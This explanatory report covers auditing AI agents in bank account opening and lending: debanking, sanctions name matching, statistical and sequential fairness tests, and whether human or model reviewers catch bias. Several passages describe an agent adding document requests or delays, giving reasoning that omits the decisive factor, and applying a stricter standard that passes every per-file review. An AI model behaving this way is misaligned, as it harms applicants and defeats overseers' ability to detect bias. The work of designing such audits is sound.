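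The OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. Its head, Jonathan Gould, called the evidence "irrefutable". Most of the restrictions that *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) describes are on industries such as coal, firearms and tobacco. The article gives no refusal rates by religion or political view, and they can't be calculated from complaints, because nobody knows how many people in each group applied or how many were refused and didn't complain.

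Gould also described obstacles short of cutting a customer off, "procedural frictions that achieved the same result." An agent could easily create such frictions by requesting extra documents. To test for this, an auditor can change a donation on a bank statement from one political party to another, or from a church to a mosque, and compare how many documents the agent requests for each version.

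### Pressure over immigration status

A second order, in May 2026, pushed banks to scrutinize customers more closely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for stricter rules on opening accounts and asked how banks could know their customers without knowing their immigration status, Boston 25 News reported. The order did not require proof of citizenship. The guidance that followed focuses on people who use an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) because they have no Social Security number, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bank Citizenship EO Muddies Noncitizen Lending* (2026).

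NCLC reports that a June 5 advisory lists as a warning sign the use of an ITIN to open an account when the applicant "lacks verified lawful immigration status". An agent could easily ignore the condition about immigration status and treat every ITIN as suspicious. The order also told regulators to consider changes to the identity-check rules by mid-November to address the risks of foreign consular identity cards (Mayer Brown, 2026).

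Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost their accounts within a few months. Experts believe the banks were responding to immigration policy. That is plausible, but the number of closures doesn't show whether immigrants lost their accounts more often than similar customers. The banks would have to publish closure rates by nationality to make that comparison possible.

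### The United Kingdom and the European Union

EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account and bars banks from discriminating by nationality or place of residence. A bank must open or refuse the account within ten business days of a complete application, so an AI agent could breach the rules through delay alone. The bank must give the specific reason for a refusal in writing, unless doing so would conflict with national security or money-laundering law.

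From July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will also require "meaningful human intervention" when a bank uses AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. As Huyut points out, the customer will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

The UK kept the basic-account rules after leaving the EU, though only designated large banks must offer the accounts. The Equality Act applies to accounts as well as loans, so a bank may have to justify a screening method that stops one ethnic group more often than others. For contracts made from April 28, 2026, UK banks must normally give 90 days' notice before closing an account, with a specific explanation. This rule has exceptions for suspected serious crime, and it is an offense to tip off a customer about a money-laundering report. UK banks must also refuse current accounts to people the government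 has identified as being in the country unlawfully.

### How much caution is justified

A bank has strong reasons to be cautious about new applicants. Under US law, it can face civil penalties even if it didn't know a customer was on a sanctions list, and fines can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of name matching. A new applicant has no history with the bank, and turning away one ordinary checking customer costs it very little. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely*, calls the ability to turn customers away a basic risk management tool.

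Being turned away can severely harm a person. The debanking order describes debt and frozen payrolls. Someone whose name resembles a name on a list also can't fix the problem by behaving differently, and may trigger the same alert at the next bank.

Banks left to themselves will probably stop too many people, because a missed match hurts the bank while a false one hurts the applicant. But the duty to check names doesn't justify a slow or repetitive check. The driver's bank can compare birth dates before it asks him anything, tell him which document would settle the matter, and record that it has cleared him so that the same alert doesn't stop him again. None of these steps lets a listed person through. Huyut concludes that open models can reduce the work only if they run behind a fixed date check and every doubt about a name goes to an investigator. That is sensible, but most of the delays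 will fall on people with ambiguous names.

### Measuring delay

An audit of account opening should measure how long applicants wait, what the agent asks of them and how many give up. Suppose a bank has these results for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Asked for more documents | 1,500 (15%) | 560 (28%) |
| Account open within a day | 8,800 (88%) | 1,480 (74%) |
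| Account open within 30 days | 9,500 (95%) | 1,780 (89%) |
| Refused | 100 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Gave up | 400 (4%) | 200 (10%) |

The refusal rates are identical, but 200 people in group B gave up, compared with the 80 who would have done so if they had quit at group A's rate. The bank should track the share of all applicants, including those who quit, who have an open account after one day and after 30 days. It shouldn't rely on the average time to open an account, because that leaves out everyone who quit after three weeks of questions.

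The auditor then compares applicants who submitted the same kinds of documents, since people without a Social Security number may need different ones. If both groups give up equally often after the same number of requests, the extra requests probably explain most of the difference. If group B still gives up more often, the documents may be harder for its members to get.

Banks don't usually record race for these accounts, but they do have each applicant's name and often the country that issued their passport. These details are the most likely to affect an identity check. Religion is much harder to estimate, and a name is a poor guide to it.

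Paired re-runs work as they do for loans when the agent is judging whether a gas bill or a used-car sale is convincing. They need a change for sanctions alerts, because the applicant's name is part of the evidence. The auditor can add invented entries to a test copy of the sanctions list, so that every test applicant's name matches an entry equally closely and every birth date differs from the entry's by ten years. The agent should clear all of these applicants. If it clears 98% of those with names common in group A but only 90% of those with names common in group B, it is applying a stricter standard to group B.

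### Estimating the errors

Suppose the bank's system wrongly flags 2% of group A and 5% of group B for name matches, and correctly flags two listed people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 (2%) | 100 (5%) |
| Correctly flagged | 2 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 99% | 98% |

An innocent person in group B is two and a half times as likely to be stopped as one in group A. But a reviewer who sees only the 304 flagged files can't learn either rate, because the files don't show how many people applied. The reviewer sees twice as many wrong flags in group A as in group B, and about the same share of each group's flags are wrong. If group B had 5,000 applicants instead of 2,000, the system would have wrongly flagged 2% of each group, and the reviewer would see the same files.

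The bank can easily count applicants, but finding out which flags were wrong is harder, especially when the agent doubts where an applicant's money came from. Refused applicants usually leave, and nobody learns whether their explanation for the money was true. The bank therefore has to re-investigate a random sample of cases, using people who don't know what the agent concluded.

Suppose the agent flagged 400 people in group A and 160 in group B over the source of their money. Investigators take 100 flagged files from each group, gather more evidence and find that 60 of the flags in group A and 80 in group B were unfounded. At those rates, about 240 of all the flags in group A and 128 in group B were wrong, which is 2.4% of group A's applicants and 6.4% of group B's. The 95% intervals run from about 2.0% to 2.8% for group A and from 5.8% to 7.0% for group B, so sampling error can't explain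 the difference. Some applicants won't answer the investigators, and the bank should report them separately instead of assuming they had something to hide.

The bank also needs to know whom the agent wrongly cleared. Random sampling works badly for sanctions matches because listed people are rare. If investigators re-check 500 unflagged files from group A and find no listed person, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 59 of the 9,798 people the system didn't flag. Running invented customers, based on real list entries, through a test copy of the system, as Huyut did, is more practical. The bank should include enough of them from each naming tradition among its customers to compare miss rates as well.

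## What monitoring one case at a time cannot show

In per-case monitoring, a person or another model reviews one decision at a time from the file and the agent's record. Its main weakness is that a reviewer usually can't find out whether race played a part in a loan denial, because the evidence isn't in the file. Sanctions alerts are easier to re-check, since an investigator can often find out whether the customer is the person on the list.

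The framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 describes two kinds of human oversight. A human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" watches the system at work and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Reviewing cases one at a time suits the rare events, but finding a difference between groups requires comparing their averages.

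### What a reviewer can catch in one file

At the example lender, someone reading a single file could catch:

- an open reference to a prohibited basis, such as a note that discounts income because it comes from public assistance
- a breach of policy, such as a denial for too much debt when debt payments take up 41% of income and the limit is 43%
- an invented fact, such as a late payment that doesn't appear in the credit report
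- a missing reason, such as a notice that mentions only the lender's internal standards

Statistics can easily miss errors in individual files. If the agent invents a late payment in three files out of 4,000, the denial rates will hardly change, but three people may lose their loans. A reviewer checking individual cases can also stop a bad denial before the applicant receives it.

However, the reviewer has to rely on the agent's written reasoning, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* found that such reasoning may omit a factor that changed the decision.

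### Why unequal treatment can pass every review

Disparate treatment depends on how the lender would have treated the same person if they had belonged to another group. The bus driver's file shows that the agent denied him for his employment history without asking about his job gap, but it can't show whether the agent would have asked a white bus driver about the same gap.

Disparate impact is visible only across many decisions. A rule that disregards second jobs held for less than 12 months looks the same in every file. To learn whether it burdens one group more, an auditor has to count the people it excludes from each group.

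A defensible reason can also hide a double standard. Suppose 100 Black and 300 white applicants each have a debt burden of 45% and savings worth two months of loan payments. The policy allows exceptions for "compensating factors", so the agent could reasonably approve or deny any of them. A fair agent might deny half of each group, which would be 50 Black and 150 white applicants. A biased agent might deny the same 150 white applicants but 70 Black applicants.

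The biased agent gives the same reason for all 220 of its denials, that the applicant's savings are too small to make up for the debt. A reviewer will uphold or reverse all 220 depending on whether they accept this reason. No race-blind rule applied to one file at a time can pick out the 20 extra denials. Reversing 20 Black applicants' denials at random would itself treat people differently because of race.

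The same problem arises across the whole lender. At the white denial rate, the agent would have denied 300 Black applicants instead of 360, but the 360 files don't show which 60 denials were the excess. There may not be 60 particular people to find. Suppose bias raised the chance of denial from 50% to 65% for 400 marginal applicants. The agent would deny about 260 of them instead of 200, and any of the 260 might have been denied without the bias.

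Even an experienced reviewer could not reliably spot the pattern from memory. Over a year of 250 working days, 60 extra denials come to about one every four days, mixed in with about five ordinary denials a day.

### How long a gap takes to show

Counting decisions by group solves this problem, but it takes time. In an average month, the example lender's agent decides 250 files from white applicants and 83 from Black applicants. With denial rates of 30% and 36%, the gap has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, so z is about 1.0, below the 1.96 needed for significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 18 points. If the true gap is 6 points, a test on one month's figures has about a 17% chance of detecting it.

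For an 80% chance, the number of decisions the auditor needs is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.315 × 0.685 × (1/0.75 + 1/0.25) / 0.06² ≈ 2,500

The 1.96 sets the significance threshold and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. The next two numbers are the overall rates of denial and approval, and the fractions in brackets reflect the mix of 75% white and 25% Black applicants. At 333 files a month, collecting 2,500 decisions takes seven to eight months, and by then the agent has made almost 40 extra denials.

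This calculation assumes that the gap stays at 6 points, that the mix of applicants doesn't change, that the decisions are independent and that the auditor tests only once, at the end. It uses the raw gap, without controlling for debt burden.

Less favorable conditions make the wait much longer. A 3-point gap takes about 10,000 decisions to detect, or two and a half years. A 6-point gap takes almost as many if Black applicants are only 5% of the files. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times, so the lender might never collect enough decisions from one version. This is a strong reason to re-run stored files, which an auditor can do without waiting for new applicants.

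### Re-running every live case

One proposed fix is for the lender to submit every live application a second time, under a name associated with another group, as part of per-case monitoring. This supplies the missing comparison, but a single comparison is nearly useless because the agent's decision can vary between runs even when the application is unchanged.

On the example lender's 1,000 marginal files, a monitor would have flagged the 70 that the agent denied only under the Black-associated name. Noise alone would produce about 50 such denials, and the monitor could not have identified which of the 70 resulted from noise.

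Running the agent more times on a single file helps, but detecting an effect can take hundreds or thousands of runs. If the agent denies a file about half the time, and changing the name shifts that rate by 10 percentage points, the auditor needs roughly 390 runs under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A 3-point shift requires about 4,400 runs under each name. In AgentFairBench's hiring tests, the group effects that Morla and colleagues found were only 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise. Detecting effects that small in one profile would take roughly 160 to 610 runs per group.

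The lender also has to decide what to do when the two decisions differ. If it approves any applicant approved in either version, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval now has a 75% chance. That may be a sensible policy, but it loosens the lender's standards for marginal files. The lender would also have to give applicants of every race the same second chance.

The auditor can pool the live re-runs instead of judging each one, but old files would give the same result sooner.

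Even a pooled result depends on how the auditor sets up the test. In a study of charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran followed up that study in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), sending 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage and changing only the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In lending, the data were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier study's for ratings, but not for rankings. A monitor should therefore present each file exactly as the live system does.

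### Comparing each decision with similar ones

Another repair is to have the monitor compare each new case with earlier ones. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, describes software that stores every past input and decision. When a new case arrives, the software searches for similar earlier cases that had a different outcome and passes them to a person. It doesn't need access to the inside of the model, and on large models it took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision.

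For a lender, this means automatically comparing files after every decision. The comparison could have matched the bus driver with the dispatcher on the day of the second decision, while there was still time to ask him for a letter.

However, someone has to define "close", and as with any file matching, the definition should use what applicants submitted, not what the agent concluded. A definition that treats job gaps of five and six months as far apart will miss the bus driver's case.

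Marginal files also produce alarms whether or not the agent is biased. Suppose the agent denies half of applicants with a certain profile, regardless of race. A denied applicant with five earlier matches will have at least one approved match 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so the monitor will raise an alarm over almost every such denial. As in any search for pairs, the auditor also has to count denied white applicants with approved Black matches before concluding anything about bias.

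Gupta and colleagues point out that a run of decisions without a violation doesn't show that the system is fair, because the pair of applicants that would reveal unfair treatment may not have applied yet.

### Adding up the evidence as it arrives

A lender could instead monitor denial rates. *FairMon* (2026), by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, presents a tool that calculates rates by group as decisions arrive and raises an alarm when the difference between groups passes a set limit. The researchers tried it on content moderation in the Google Play Store. They found that the share of German-language decisions made automatically often fell below 80% but approached 100% on weekends, a pattern that would not have been visible in any single decision.

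A simple limit doesn't account for chance, though. If the example lender set an alarm for any monthly gap above 5 points, a perfectly fair agent would trigger it in about four months out of ten.

Repeating a significance test every month also raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing many judgments at once does. If each test uses only that month's figures, a fair agent has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If each test uses all the data collected so far, the chance is about 20%. The auditor could set a stricter threshold for each test, but would then take longer to detect a real gap.

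*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), by Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, offers a test that an auditor can check after every decision. Imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets that the agent denies Black applicants more often. Each bet compares new decisions from the two groups and multiplies the skeptic's money by

1 + stake × (Black denial rate − white denial rate)

If the agent is fair, the bets are fair too, and the skeptic's money stays at $1 on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a mathematical result called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check as often as they like, stop when the money reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

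Suppose the stake is 0.2, and three white applicants' decisions arrive for each Black applicant's. The first five bets might go like this:

| Black applicant | White applicants denied | Multiply by | Skeptic's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 0 of 3 | 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 1.20 | $1.20 |
| Approved | 1 of 3 | 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.33) = 0.93 | $1.12 |
| Approved | 0 of 3 | 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 0) = 1.00 | $1.12 |
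| Denied | 1 of 3 | 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.33) = 1.13 | $1.27 |
| Approved | 2 of 3 | 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.67) = 0.87 | $1.10 |

Five bets provide almost no evidence, but with true denial rates of 36% and 30%, the money grows by about 0.6% per bet in the long run. It reaches $20 after about 490 bets on average, which takes the example lender about six months. The time varies a lot between runs, and the chance of reaching $20 within seven and a half months is roughly three in four. The test is therefore about as powerful as waiting for 2,500 decisions, but it lets the auditor stop early if the evidence is strong.

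A stake of 0.2 is close to ideal for a 6-point gap. A stake of 0.1 would take about eight months, and with a stake of 0.4 the losses would cancel nearly all the gains. Since an auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts the stake after each bet, based only on earlier results. The formula can also reverse the direction of the bet, to cover the case where the agent denies white applicants more often. Finding the right stake takes time, so a real test would usually be slower than this example.

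The researchers compared their method with repeated ordinary tests on data on credit defaults, income and health insurance. The ordinary tests were occasionally faster, but only when their false alarm rate was above 50%.

Two extensions are useful for lenders:

- **Small gaps.** The skeptic can bet only on gaps larger than, say, 2 points, by subtracting 0.02 from the difference each time. The wait becomes longer, because a 6-point gap then counts as only 4 points.
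- **New versions.** The test still works if a gap appears partway through. A lender that knows when the agent changed can also start a new test for each version, but each one brings another 5% chance of a false alarm unless the lender raises the $20 target.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), by Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, provides a running estimate instead of an alarm. After each decision, the monitor updates the range in which the true gap probably lies, and the range narrows as decisions accumulate. The researchers distinguish a "pointwise" range, which has, for example, a 95% chance of being right on any one chosen day, from a "uniform" range, which has a 95% chance of being right on every day at once. An auditor who checks daily and acts on the first alarming result needs the uniform range, which is wider. Both assume that the system doesn't change, so a new model needs a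 new estimate.

None of these methods shows why a gap exists. The skeptic would also win a lot if the gap existed only because Black applicants had heavier debts. The auditor can recalculate debt burdens from applicants' documents and run the bets separately among applicants with similar burdens, but each comparison will then have fewer decisions and take longer.

### Whether human reviewers reduce bias

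The best evidence on human review in lending comes from a 2024 study by the European Commission's research center, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a loan or a job from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game about repaying money or done a set of sums, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

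A third of the professionals got no AI advice, a third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had favored women, but with the discriminatory model they favored men, and they also discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the bias in favor of women but didn't reduce the bias by nationality.

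Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, the reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply obeying the software. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it, and their decisions reflected both their own bias and some of the model's.

The experiment was artificial, with stakes of a few euros and no real loan files. How much people rely on AI also varies widely. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people picked the candidates favored by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, but chose equally across groups without it.

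A study of real recruiting suggests the opposite. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya and Bogers analyzed more than 58,000 job searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters working alone produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

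Recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, so the kinds of jobs they used them for may explain part of the difference. The portal also hid candidates' names and gender. More importantly, the recruiters viewed about 106 résumés per job on average and could compare candidates, which someone reviewing loan denials one at a time can't do.

A lender should therefore measure what its own reviewers do. Suppose reviewers at the example lender reverse 10% of the agent's denials of white applicants and 5% of its denials of Black applicants:

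| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's denials | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 6 points |
| Reversed by reviewers | 90 | 18 | |
| Final denials | 810 of 3,000 (27%) | 342 of 1,000 (34.2%) | 7.2 points |

Every reversal helps an applicant and may be correct, yet the reviews widen the gap. The lender can discover this only if it keeps the agent's original decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes the Commission's experiment, also calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes and for giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

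### Whether another model can check the agent

A second model is a cheaper reviewer, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both models treat delivery work as unstable, the reviewer will approve the agent's denials of delivery workers' applications.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each wrongly accept 10% of unsound denials. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

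0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.7%

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana used this formula to study 15 open models as they judged whether statements were true. Depending on the pair of models, up to 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families made little difference. In one comparison based on the models' internal calculations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also mattered, and a reviewer from a different family isn't necessarily more accurate.

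Other studies differ on how much the choice of developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared substantially more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging responses were about as correlated across providers as within one. Both found that greater accuracy doesn't make errors more independent, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities grow.

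Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Changing the type of reviewer may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two tended to make errors in the same places.

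A model that resists a bias in its own decisions isn't always good at catching it in another model's. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Wang, Lou and colleagues had a second model inspect the first one's reasoning before giving a final answer. Kimi-K2.5 was among the most resistant models when working alone but was weak at auditing biased reasoning from Qwen2.5-72B. The study tested biases such as deferring to authority or following the crowd, so the result may not carry over to racial bias. It still suggests testing a reviewer on the agent's actual mistakes before relying on its reviews.

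A lender can also test how much a reviewer constrains the agent. Gorbett and colleagues catch certain errors by asking models about opposite statements, since a model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one. The lender can similarly show the reviewer a marginal file twice, once with a well-argued approval and once with a well-argued denial. If the reviewer passes both, the agent can favor either group on files like that one without the reviewer objecting. This can happen even when the reviewer makes no mistake, because the policy may allow either decision.

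Even a perfectly accurate reviewer would face this limit. It could correctly find every denial defensible while the agent applied a stricter standard to Black applicants.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a lender solves all these problems and somehow knows which applicants would repay, including those it denied. It still has to choose what to equalize. Three common measures are:

- **Demographic parity**, which requires equal approval rates for each group.
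- **Equalized odds**, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default.
- **Predictive parity**, which here requires equal default rates among the people approved.

When the groups have different default rates, these measures conflict. Suppose 95% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants would repay, and an agent satisfies equalized odds exactly:

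| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay, and approved | 760 of 950 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Would default, and approved | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Approval rate | 78% | 76% |
| Default rate among those approved | 2.6% | 5.3% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate for both groups, which satisfies equalized odds, but its approval rates and the default rates among approved applicants differ between the groups. To equalize approval rates, it would have to approve 20 more Black applicants or 20 fewer white ones, which would violate equalized odds. To equalize default rates, it would have to approve only about 19 of the 100 Black applicants who would default, instead of 40. That would also violate equalized odds, and in practice a stricter standard would turn away some Black applicants who would have repaid.

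Different numbers wouldn't remove the conflict. If a share *b* of a group would repay, and the agent approves a share *t* of those who would repay and *f* of those who would default, the group's approval rate is

*f* + *b*(*t* − *f*)

If the two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *b*, their approval rates will differ unless *t* equals *f*, which means the agent can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. The default rate among approved applicants will also differ, unless the agent never approves anyone who would default.

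This problem became famous through COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Baumeister and colleagues cite it as violating equalized odds because its error rates differed sharply between Black and white Americans. Its developer defended it by saying that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that when the groups' underlying rates differ, an imperfect tool generally can't meet both standards.

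US lending law partly settles which measure to use. A lender can't use a different cutoff for each race, even to balance one of these measures. It also doesn't have to achieve demographic parity, because it can justify unequal approval rates. As with statistical controls, the auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the results.

### Which method answers which question

The numbers below are for the example lender and give about an 80% chance of detecting the effect, unless the table states otherwise.

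| Question | Method | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent break policy, invent a fact or openly use a prohibited basis? | Per-case monitoring | One file with its complete log |
| Did the agent treat this applicant worse than a similar one? | File comparison | One denied and one approved applicant, with both logs |
| Does the name affect the decision on this file? | Repeated paired re-runs | About 390 runs under each name for a 10-point effect |
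| Do names affect marginal files in general? | Paired re-runs across many files | About 960 marginal files for a 3-point effect |
| Do denial rates differ between groups? | One significance test | About 2,500 decisions for a 6-point gap |
| Is a gap emerging now? | Sequential test | No fixed number; about 2,000 decisions on average for a 6-point gap, with a well-chosen stake |
| Does a particular practice cause a disparate impact? | Re-runs with that practice changed | Complete stored files, applicants' groups, and evidence on the business need and the alternatives |
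| Do reviewers reduce or add to the gap? | Comparison of decisions before and after review | About a year of denials to tell a 5% reversal rate from a 10% one |
| Does the agent judge risk equally well for each group? | Comparison of loan outcomes | Several years of repayment records, and a choice of fairness measure |
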